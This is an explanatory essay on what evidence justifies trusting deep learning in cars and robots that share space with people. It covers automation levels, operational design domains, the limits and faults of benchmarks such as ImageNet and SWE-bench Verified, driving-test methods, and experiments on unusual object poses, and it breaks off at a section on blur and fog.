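# Trust in deep learning where people share space with machines: why benchmark success is not enough, and what evidence would be

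## What justified trust means and why shared roads need more of it

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. It is behind much of the progress computers have made since 2012 in recognising images and handling language, and engineers now put it into cars, aircraft and robots that move among people. The technique earned its reputation through high scores on test sets, but judging whether a pedestrian can rely on it takes other kinds of evidence.

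The core of such software is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network to find pedestrians, engineers collect camera images, and people mark every pedestrian in them by hand. The network produces a guess about where the pedestrians are in each image. A formula called the loss function measures how wrong the guess is. The loss increases if the network misses a person or puts a box in the wrong place. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and use the network on new images.

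Nobody gives a deep learning system a written description of a pedestrian; its behavior is determined by the data it is trained on. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, count this among the main differences from ordinary software, whose behavior is determined by written instructions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains why this matters for safety. Training rarely reduces the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images guarantees nothing about the next image after release. Statistical theory offers bounds on the error, but they depend on assumptions that fail in practice. An inspector also cannot find a large network's gaps by examining its internals.

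### Trust, trustworthiness and evidence

Arguments about driverless cars often go wrong because people use one word, trust, for several things.

In everyday speech, trust is a person's attitude. Delseny and colleagues, whose group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, note that in their industries trusting a system means entrusting one's life to it. A passenger can trust a system without any evidence and lose that trust overnight because of one crash video.

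*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and automated vehicles by researchers in China and Hong Kong, defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that the machine keeps finishing its tasks while the risk stays within acceptable bounds. A car that never leaves the garage fails this definition because it completes no trips, and so does a car that completes 99,999 trips and kills someone on the next one, despite its high average success rate. The survey applies the term to the whole deployed system. A network may recognise every pedestrian while the planning software behind it picks an unsafe path, and a steady controller will then steer the car along that path. A benchmark scores one component on a fixed set of test items, so it can't establish trustworthiness.

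Justified trust is reliance on a system backed by evidence that is strong enough given the harm its failure could cause. A system can be safe before anyone has that evidence. A new driverless car might be safer than any human driver on the day it leaves the factory, but nobody could know that yet, so a passenger who relied on it would only have guessed right.

The language about harm in that definition comes from safety engineering. The National Academies define risk as how often harm occurs combined with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given context, and a system is considered safe when its risk is below that level. No system is absolutely safe. Engineers set stricter requirements for systems whose failure could do more harm. Under functional safety standards, the lowest grade might be enough for the traffic lights at an intersection, while an aircraft's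 electronic flight controls need the highest, with more redundancy and tougher tests. Risk depends partly on reliability, the probability that a system works without a given kind of failure over a stated exposure, such as a number of miles.

The National Academies committee wants the public to know the risks and benefits of machine learning, and is careful not to urge people to trust it. Justified trust requires evidence that a system performs well before people rely on it. The committee warns that fast-moving products can reverse this order, and it describes deployments in which people presume that a system performs well until it demonstrably fails.

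### Who is driving, and where

The amount of evidence needed to trust an automated car depends first on whether a person is there to catch its mistakes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard scale of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic aids only, such as anti-lock brakes | Drives |
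| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drives, with that help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed in certain conditions | Supervises at all times, ready to take over |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May disengage, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a defined domain | Nothing, inside that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

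An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in stated conditions with no person supervising. SAE International applies the term to Levels 3 to 5; Level 2 is driver assistance. When nothing goes wrong, a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may steer, brake and change lanes so similarly that a passenger could not tell them apart. They differ in who handles the software's errors. Level 2 relies on an attentive human to catch them, so the relevant evidence concerns the software and the human together, whereas Level 4 software has to handle them itself. Legal responsibility tends to follow a similar division. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver stays responsible at Level 2, and liability passes to the manufacturer from Level 3 up.

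The stated conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to work. An ODD can be very narrow. S&P Global notes that the Level 3 systems BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany worked, until recently, only in good weather, on approved motorways and at up to 60 km/h. A narrow ODD makes a product less appealing (BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year), but it makes the evidence far easier to gather. It might be possible to establish whether a car is safe on a particular dry motorway below 60 km/h, but not whether it is safe in general.

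An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if the car stays inside it, so the car needs a way to detect when it is leaving. The National Academies give the example of a system designed for freeways in daylight and fair weather. Satellite positioning can easily confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting fog may require another camera and another learned component, which makes errors of its own and has some of the same weaknesses as the driving system.

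### From a photo tagger to a car at a crossing

Consider three uses of much the same technology. A photo tagger sorts holiday pictures by what is in them. A translation tool turns a Portuguese email into English. A driverless car approaches a crossing where a woman with a pushchair is waiting. The case for asking more of the car is short:

1. The evidence that a system needs grows with the harm that its failures can do.
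2. Failures at the crossing can do far more harm than failures in the photo album or the email, and less stands between the error and the harm.
3. So evidence that is good enough for the tagger and the translation tool isn't good enough for the car.

Safety engineers already work by the opening premise. Most of the dispute is about the crossing, and six differences bear on it.

One difference is who gets hurt. A photo tagger's mistakes mostly affect the owner who chose it, but the woman at the crossing did not choose the approaching car and may not even know that it has no driver. Medical research handles a related problem by having a review board examine an experiment on people before it begins. The National Academies committee wants a similar degree of planning and oversight for groups that deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems. The argument from consent is limited, since pedestrians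 never agreed to human drivers either, but it does shift the burden of proof. Because the woman cannot choose which car comes round the corner, somebody else has to examine the evidence on her behalf.

Errors on shared roads can also cause harm that can't be undone. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes speech software that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. On a telephone menu, the caller gets annoyed and tries again. The same brittleness in software that perceives a road can kill someone. When mistakes are minor and reversible, a good average is a fair summary of how well a system works, because the successes make up for the failures. But avoiding ten thousand pedestrians doesn't make up for hitting one, so an average is not a fair summary of how well a car drives.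 Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

A reader who meets an odd sentence in a translation can reread it and ask the sender what it means. A driver has far less time, because at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, human intervention offers little protection when the operator notices a problem too late or lacks the information, time or authority to act. Level 2 driving relies on a person to supervise the car, but people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Cummings traces several deaths, in Tesla cars using the Autopilot assistance feature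 and in a 2018 test of an Uber car, to automation that failed to detect what was in front of it and to inattentive drivers who didn't realise that the car still needed their judgement.

Exposure is a trickier point than it looks, because taggers and translation tools also run at enormous scale. Johnson (2022), in an invited talk, even defined one of her two classes of AI system by the combination of large scale and low consequence. Scale does little damage while each error costs next to nothing. At a crossing it does. Take some invented round numbers: 1,000 cars, each meeting pedestrians at 200 crossings a day, and one dangerous misjudgement per million meetings. That makes 200,000 meetings a day and a dangerous misjudgement every five days. (A misjudged crossing and a mislabelled photograph are different units, since a car takes many images of the same pedestrian as it approaches. Even so,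 the 5 percent error that counts as excellent on a well-known image benchmark is a long way from one in a million.)

The surroundings differ too. Safety engineers call a world closed when they can map and model everything in it, and open when they can't. Roads are open because sooner or later a car meets a vehicle, an animal or a costume that appears nowhere in its training data, even inside its ODD. A photo tagger also gets strange pictures, but pictures don't react to it as people react to a car. If the car edges forward, the woman may step back, wave it through or hurry across, and a cyclist behind her may swerve. The National Academies point out that predicting this takes social convention as well as physics. Cummings describes a small collision in Las Vegas in 2017 in which a lorry driver relied on such a convention. He backed up very slowly to gain room and expected the shuttle behind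 him to back up too, as any driver would, but it had no driver and could not reverse.

A system trained for one setting may also perform poorly in a slightly different one. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track a little, the human champions won easily, though only a trophy was at stake.

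Finally, cars in a fleet share faults. Cars that run the same software version carry the same network, so an input that defeats one is likely to defeat them all, whereas a human driver who misreads a certain kind of junction tells us little about the next driver. The National Academies mention an image classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. This unintended shortcut would not have shown up on any test set with snowy bears. If 1,000 cars carried a similar shortcut, they could all be on the road before anyone noticed it. Backup components inside a single car may also help less than their number suggests because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes, they can share software, calibration or a power supply. Shared software does let engineers correct a known fault in every car at once, which has never been possible with human drivers. But the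 corrected software is a new configuration, and evidence about the old one doesn't automatically carry over.

These differences make each other worse. A high chance of meeting something new would matter less if a person had time to step in, and a fault that every car shares would matter less if its results were reversible. Together they make a strong case for the National Academies' recommendation to reverse the usual order, so that manufacturers demonstrate adequate safety before broad use and investigators don't have to discover from accidents that it was missing. They also mean that a useful claim about a car has to name the software version, the roads, the weather and the kind of failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls such claims bounded, and no amount of testing could support an unbounded one.

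The argument also applies to other shared spaces. Aviation shows how low the risk can be where safety evidence is strong. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. Robots in factories and warehouses pose a milder problem because the operator can train the staff and restrict access to the floor, though Frueh gives the example of a robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. Delivery robots on pavements are light and slow, so a collision does less damage, but they travel among dogs and among people who haven't agreed to the risk, including children and people with white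 canes. Stopping is also not always safe, since a robot that is balancing, or holding a load over someone's foot, may do more harm by freezing than by carrying on.

### Objections

Readers who work in vision or language may find the photo tagger an unfair example, because some errors in their fields are much more serious than a dented bumper. Deep networks also interpret medical scans, and software agents (language models that carry out actions on a computer) can delete records or move money.

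This objection is right, but it corrects the argument without defeating it. The line depends on the consequences of using a system, not on its technical field. Johnson drew it that way, since her other class consists of systems whose predictions support decisions with a profound effect on people's lives, whatever the underlying method. The same image network can fall on one side of the line in a photo album and on the other in a car. The list of differences helps to place the awkward cases. A network that reads scans usually advises a doctor, who has time to look again and remains responsible for the patient, so the clinic has one of the protections missing at the crossing. Without the doctor, the network needs evidence closer to what a car needs, and so does a software agent that acts without anyone approving each step. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, concludes that even the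 most capable models can't yet operate safely without human supervision where their failures would cause harm, and that benchmark scores have risen without matching gains in real-world reliability. Cars remain the better example because they combine nearly all the differences, and do so in public.

A harder objection is that people can get a driving licence after a short test, so it is unclear why an ADS should have to do more. An examiner watches a teenager make some turns, park and stop at a few signs, and then permits them to drive at motorway speed for decades. An ADS could quite possibly pass on the same route.

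Cummings sorts driving into four kinds of behaviour, in order of rising uncertainty. Drivers use skill to stay between the lines, rules to stop at a stop sign, knowledge to work out that the red shape behind a branch is a stop sign, and expertise to get through a junction where the signs contradict each other. Cummings doesn't discuss driving tests, but her scheme fits them well. A test samples skill and rules, while examiners assume nearly all the knowledge and expertise, based on what they already know before the candidate starts the engine.

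The examiner can extend that credit because the candidate is a person. She sees the world roughly as the examiner does, so if she recognises a stop sign in sunshine she will recognise one with snow on it. Nobody needs to check that she has common sense about children, balls and ice-cream vans. She will be in the car, so a crash could injure her, and she knows that a bad one could lose her the licence, her savings or her freedom. Millions of earlier candidates shared all of this with her. Because of that shared background, the examiner can learn something from half an hour of ordinary driving about how she would handle situations that never came up.

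The examiner cannot assume that a network has any such background. A network that recognises upright motorcycles may fail to recognise one lying in the road after a crash, according to 2018 research on familiar objects in odd poses that Cummings cites, and a smooth test drive would not reveal this. Cummings also says automation is strongest at skill-based tasks, which the driving test examines most closely, so the test would tend to overrate a machine's ability. Her general claim that machine learning cannot do the kind of reasoning that fills in a half-hidden sign deserves more caution, because she wrote it in 2021 and the National Academies report that some researchers now see an approximation of reasoning in the largest models. Even if the newest networks can reason this way, an examiner would still have to test whether the one in this car does, and how dependably, whereas she could take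 the ability for granted in a teenager.

Fear and liability don't carry over neatly from human drivers to automated cars either. Liability gives the manufacturer a motive to test hard before release, but it doesn't replace the sudden fear that makes a driver lift her foot off the accelerator before she has worked out what she is looking at. Engineers can build in something similar, as the National Academies recommend, by making the car slow down and leave more room when the network's uncertainty is high. This only works if the network's uncertainty is high when it is about to be wrong, which also needs evidence.

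The objection is still partly right. Examiners are generous to humans. People who pass the test go on to drive drunk, tired or with a phone in one hand, and fear of injury doesn't stop them, whereas an ADS does none of these things. Engineers can also test a network in ways that no human learner would accept. So the comparison shows that an examiner learns much less from a short test of a network than from a short test of a person, but only the record on the road can show whether the person drives better.

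The last objection is that collecting evidence takes time, and if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people will die in the meantime in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Cummings, who is no enthusiast, accepts that demanding perfection could deprive society of the benefits of a useful technology. In discussing tolerable risk, the National Academies similarly point out that aviation exists because the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today.

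The Wright brothers, however, were risking their own lives, whereas self-driving cars also endanger other people on the road. The case for early release also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, and finding that out requires the same evidence that would delay their release. If the cars turn out to be more dangerous, releasing them early will also lose lives. Researchers have modelled the effects of delay under different assumptions, and the results depend heavily on how safe the cars are at the start and how fast they improve.

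The objection does show that evidence is burdensome to gather and that nobody should ask for more of it than the possible harm warrants. Justified trust doesn't require perfection, or keeping every car off the road until the proof is complete. A company can start with a small fleet in a narrow ODD, where failures are rarer and fewer people are exposed to them, and widen the domain as the record grows. If that record becomes good enough, continuing to refuse to rely on the cars is unjustified.

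## Benchmark scores: how vision and language systems earned their reputation

The benchmarks behind deep learning's reputation let researchers who have never met compare their systems on the same items, and competition on a few of them drove much of the field's early progress.

ImageNet is the best-known example. Its makers gathered photographs from image search engines such as Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched a label, such as "goldfish" or "throne". They kept only the photographs that a clear majority picked. The most widely used version has 1,000 labels, and its annual competition counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a system's five best guesses. According to the National Academies, deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26 percent to under 3 percent.

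Language researchers built shared tests of their own, including SuperGLUE, which covers English comprehension, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best systems now match or beat human scores on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU.

### Saturated tests and faulty items

As models improve, a benchmark eventually becomes saturated, meaning the top models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives ImageNet as an example, since most new models score near the maximum. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, compared the spread among the top models with the measurement uncertainty on 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Harder replacements don't stay useful for long either. According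 to Stanford HAI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be difficult for AI.

Near-perfect benchmark scores are good news for a photo tagger but a problem for a self-driving car, because the rare errors that remain are the ones that injure people, and some of the apparent errors are faults in the test.

SWE-bench Verified shows how large those faults can be. It consists of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI curated the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each candidate problem. After the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over six months, the company investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports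 that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and that they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected working repairs.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set, even if the other 362 are all sound. Other defects pushed scores up. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which meant it had seen them in training. One model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks were also broken.

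The first audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers, because OpenAI examined problems that a model often failed. That method is better suited to finding tests that reject right answers. This gap matters more for safety than for programming. Nobody would have an obvious reason to check a driving benchmark that accepted wrong answers, even though it would make a dangerous car look safe.

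### What a score measures

Even a faultless benchmark measures something narrower than its reputation suggests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write out the standard definition. For a network f and a test set S made up of items x with labels y,

error = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[f(x) ≠ y]

The bracket equals 1 when the network's answer differs from the label and 0 when it matches, so the score is the fraction of items the network gets wrong.

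Researchers use this average to estimate how often the network will be wrong on new items. The estimate depends on the new items coming from the same source as the test items, which usually come from the same source as the training data. This is roughly true of holiday photographs, but it may not be true of images from a car driven in a new city or in snow for the first time. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. The next section describes controlled experiments that show how much this difference can reduce accuracy.

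A plain average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two detectors each label 10,000 objects on a street and get 100 wrong, so both score 99 percent. One labels 100 parked vans as parked cars, while the other labels 90 vans as cars and misses 10 children.

The size of a test set also limits what it can measure. Recht and colleagues used 10,000 images, which is enough to measure a network's accuracy to within about one percentage point. But a network that makes one error in 100,000 images and one that makes one error in a million would both probably get all 10,000 right.

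A network that does well on a hard test may still do badly on easier tasks. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for humans.

### The ImageNet retest

Recht and colleagues checked the assumption about new items under conditions that should have favoured the networks. They built a second ImageNet test set using photographs from the same site and a similar period, and gave the workers the same instructions. They ran existing networks on it without retraining. The best network's first guess was correct for 72 percent of the new images, down from 83 percent on the original test set, and every network lost roughly 11 to 14 points.

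The drop was too large to be chance, since the margin of error was about one point. The networks' rankings stayed almost the same, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. This was evidence against the usual suspicion that years of competition had tuned the networks to the old test images, because then the newest networks should have lost the most and the rankings should have changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photographs from their pool.

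Two later groups thought even this underrated the networks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the two sets. The team had tried to make the new photographs as recognisable as the old ones, measured by the share of workers who picked each photograph for its label. With only about ten workers per photograph, that share is noisy, so some ambiguous photographs got into the new set through a lucky run of votes. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the few that land heads every time. Their records match those of two-headed coins, but another ten flips would expose them. When Engstrom's team measured again with 40 workers per photograph, the workers picked the old photographs 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent.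 Correcting for the matching bias left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to photographs with more than one right answer. A picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, but ImageNet accepts one label. They let each of 315 networks make as many guesses as a photograph had valid labels, and the gap between the two sets shrank substantially. They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0 percent of the old photographs and 34.4 percent of the new ones have several valid labels. That difference looks too small to explain the eleven-point gap by itself, unless the new photographs are also more crowded, so both explanations probably contribute.

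If the critics are right, the networks were better than the retest suggested. But the dispute makes the score look less reliable, because a change in how workers voted on photographs moved it by several points, and nobody reading the headline figure would know about that change. The score also depends on how carefully the photographs are labelled. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the original test photographs more carefully and found that the recent gains were substantially smaller than the old labels had suggested. Recht's team couldn't have detected this, because it had deliberately copied the old labelling procedure.

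Later networks have narrowed the gap. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) scores 85.4 percent on the original set and 80.2 percent on the new one, a difference of about five points. Its smallest model scores 78.4 percent on the original set, close to the 78.3 percent of a network in the 2019 study. On the new set, the older network's score fell by 11.3 points and the recent one's by 6.7. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the recent models were trained on 5.4 billion captioned images from the web and tested without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Still, the improvement looks real, and probably comes partly from the much broader training data.

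### From a miss rate to a crash rate

On a benchmark, 99.9 percent looks close to perfect. Whether it's good enough for a road depends on how often the car faces the test, and a short calculation shows the scale of the problem. The first two inputs are assumptions, chosen because they are round, and don't describe any real car:

- Given one image of each pedestrian, the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000.
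- The car meets 10 pedestrians per mile.
- Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. This human baseline comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and covers the areas where it operates. (A later section explains how the company builds it.)

A system that encounters ten pedestrians per mile and misses 1 in 1,000 will miss an average of one every 100 miles. A rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles means one such crash about every 4.8 million miles, a distance roughly 48,000 times as long.

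Failing to detect a pedestrian does not always lead to an injury, because most pedestrians are on the pavement and the car has more than one chance to detect those who aren't. The table shows one way these protections could close the gap. All the shares in it are invented.

| What prevents a serious injury | Share of remaining misses that still get through | Miles per remaining miss |
|---|---|---|
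| Nothing yet | All | 100 |
| The pedestrian is not in the car's path | 1 in 20 | 2,000 |
| A later camera image reveals the pedestrian in time to stop | 1 in 20 | 40,000 |
| Another sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, does so | 1 in 10 | 400,000 |
| Late braking makes the impact milder | 1 in 4 | 1.6 million |
| The pedestrian or another driver reacts | 1 in 3 | 4.8 million |

None of the shares is absurd, so a car whose detector scores 99.9 percent on the benchmark could in principle be as safe as a human driver. But the benchmark is evidence only for the first row, and engineers would need separate evidence for every other row. Even then, the car would at best match the human baseline, and only if its other mistakes caused no serious injuries. The baseline counts serious injuries to everyone, including the occupants of cars that collide at junctions.

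The table also relies on an unstated assumption that each share holds for the misses that got past all the rows above it, and those are the difficult cases. If a man in dark clothes is hard to see in one image at night, he will be hard to see in the next one, and other drivers may not see him either.

This matters a great deal when a detector gets several images of the same person. Suppose a much worse detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of single images and gets five images of each person. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, so that a detector that misses a person once always misses that person, the chance is still 1 in 10.

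Real detectors presumably fall between the two, but even a small correlation can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that a detector can't detect 1 pedestrian in 100 in any image, perhaps because of an unusual pose, and misses each of the others independently in about 9 percent of images. Its overall miss rate per image is still about 10 percent. Over five images it misses about 1 pedestrian in 100, a thousand times as many as if all its misses were independent. Fifty images would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining misses are people the network can't detect in any image.

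A benchmark that scores single images gives all three detectors the same 90 percent. To tell them apart, engineers have to follow each pedestrian through a whole sequence and count how many each detector finds too late or never finds. The fatal Uber test crash of 2018 shows that a system can fail on a stream of images even without missing a pedestrian completely. According to the National Academies, the software kept reclassifying the woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and this delayed the braking.

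### Driving benchmarks

One remedy is to score the driving instead of the detection. For several years researchers usually did this with nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes, each 20 seconds long. A network receives the recording up to some moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Researchers then measure how far the plan is from the human driver's path and how often it would hit something in the recording. They call this open-loop testing because the car never carries out the plan, so the next image shows what the human driver saw, however bad the plan was.

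Many groups reported progress this way with end-to-end networks, which learn the whole task from camera images to planned path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much the cameras contributed by training a small network without them. It received only the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a simple driving command. Its plans lay an average of 0.35 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.46 metres for UniAD and 0.37 metres for VAD, two prominent camera-based systems, when they also had the motion data. Its rate of planned collisions was about the same as theirs.

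A driving test is flawed if a system can do well on it without seeing the road. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually the right plan. A rule that always continued straight at the current speed came within 0.83 metres of the human path on average. When they fed blank images to VAD, it could no longer detect anything, yet its plans hardly got worse. When they told it the car was travelling at 100 metres per second, the plans became absurd. The network had learned to rely on the car's own motion, a shortcut much like the snow behind the bears.

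This was partly hidden because the scoring rules barely penalised plans that left the road. When Li's team counted how often plans crossed the road's edge, the blind network's did so in 2.93 percent of cases and UniAD's in 1.59 percent. The cameras had helped UniAD stay on the road, but the established scores did not reward that.

A closed-loop test lets the system's actions change what it sees next. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from there, and the network has to recover. Small errors can therefore build up into a crash, which cannot happen when the system is tested on a recording. *EgoFSD* (2024) tests a driving network on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark covers 44 kinds of interaction with other traffic, and its measures include how many routes the car completes successfully, which would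 be difficult for a network that ignores its cameras.

Simulators don't quite reproduce how real road users behave or what real camera images look like, as Li and colleagues point out. A closed-loop score therefore measures driving in the simulator. How well it predicts driving on a real street is a separate question, which matters especially when a company uses simulation to decide on a release. In robotics, the gap between simulated and real performance can be wide. Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 89.4 percent on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but only 12 percent on real household tasks. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so simulation explains only part of the gap.

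The same caution applies to vision-language-action models, newer driving networks that combine camera images with a language model and output driving actions. A fair closed-loop test would score what the car does, because a fluent description of a cyclist doesn't show that the car will brake for her. The test would also include a check like Li's, in which engineers blank the cameras and see whether the driving gets worse.

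*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing remains useful if researchers choose the recordings and measures well, and that its speed helps them develop algorithms quickly. This seems a good reason for a research group with many ideas to try quickly to use open-loop tests, but a much weaker reason for a pedestrian to rely on the results.

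### What benchmarks are still good for

The ImageNet retest contains the best argument for benchmarks as well as the best-known argument against them. The scores fell, but the ranking barely moved, so an engineer who had used the old test to choose between two networks would usually have chosen correctly. Comparison needs less from a test than an absolute claim does, because a flaw that affects every network equally cancels out. (It stops working when the leaders are packed together near the ceiling.)

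Benchmarks are also better at showing that a system is unfit for use than at showing that it is fit. A detector that misses a tenth of the pedestrians in clear daylight photographs isn't ready for a road, and discovering this with a benchmark is inexpensive and endangers nobody. After each software update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same fixed test and look for anything that got worse.

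The National Academies propose better benchmarks, with data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Engineers would train the network until its risk was tolerable across a range of assumptions about how common each scenario is. Recognising a hundred parked vans could not then make up for overlooking a child near a school. The committee notes that few public data sets exist for safety-critical systems of any kind. Building the proposed ones would take engineers who know the roads as well as the networks, because somebody has to think of a scenario before a benchmark can include it.

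## Controlled experiments: how deep networks fail on unfamiliar inputs

To find weaknesses that benchmarks miss, researchers take an input that a network handles well, change one thing about it and measure how much the network's performance drops. Because they change nothing else, they know what caused the drop.

The change creates a distribution shift, which means that the network trains on images x and labels y from one distribution, P(x, y), but is used on data from another, Q(x, y). Most of these experiments alter only the images. Fog, for example, changes how a bus looks, but the correct label is still "bus". In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) distinguish errors on new inputs of a familiar kind, errors caused by distribution shift, and errors that an attacker provokes on purpose.

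### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects, including a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 network correctly named 83 percent of the renders in ordinary views, slightly above its accuracy on ImageNet photographs, so the renders were realistic enough for the test. When the team rotated and moved the objects at random, median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09 percent.

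In the median case, turning a correctly labelled object by only 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, produced a wrong label. Two other ImageNet classifiers also mislabelled more than 99 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and an object detector trained on different photographs failed on 75.5 percent of them.

The 3 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a car would fail, because few fire engines on real roads are upside down. The retraining result is more worrying. When the team trained a network on odd poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent, but on seven other objects from the same classes it was still 89.2 percent. The network had learned what those particular objects look like from odd angles, and little of this transferred to others of the same class. Cummings makes a related practical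 point that each new sensor, and each new condition it meets, may need another large round of data collection. Thirty objects is a very small training set, though, and later networks have trained on billions of images.

Some networks handle unusual poses much better than others. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared people and networks on 147 images of 51 objects, with two labels to choose from for each image, so guessing would score 50 percent. With no time limit, people named 98.9 percent of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1 percent. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude, which handle both images and text, also did much worse on rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent. The researchers had chosen about half of the rotated images because another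 network failed on them, which may have been unfair to the networks. On the other half, the best vision-only network still scored only 82 percent.

People lost much of their advantage when they saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average to answer, and a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. A driver who glances at an overturned van may therefore have some of the same trouble as the network.

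More recent results are mixed. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text together, were tested on detecting that an object had been rotated. They succeeded 87.8 percent of the time on average, and the strongest were nearly perfect, but detecting a rotation is easier than naming the object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares large pretrained vision networks on viewpoints they have not been shown. DINOv3 and CLIP performed relatively well, while SigLIP2 and especially TIPS got much worse at extreme angles. Engineers can therefore no longer assume that a network will fail on odd poses, though it still may.

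Detectors can also miss people in ordinary poses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people more often when they were side-on, had their legs together or held their arms straight. A car typically sees people side-on when they cross in front of it. Hidden legs were associated with more misses than a hidden head, and one detector, ALFNet, had a miss rate about 30 percentage points higher when a knee or ankle was hidden. The study compares groups in existing photographs, so part of the difference may come from whatever was hiding the legs, such as a crowd or a parked car.

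In the same data, the share of pedestrians a network missed depended heavily on the confidence score the team required. The network attaches this score, a number between 0 and 1, to each guess. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector, missed 1.2 percent of pedestrians when the team accepted every guess and 10.8 percent when it accepted only guesses scored 0.75 or higher. For ALFNet, the miss rate rose from 7.2 to 60.6 percent. But a car that accepted every guess would brake for pedestrians who aren't there.

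### Blur, fog and glare

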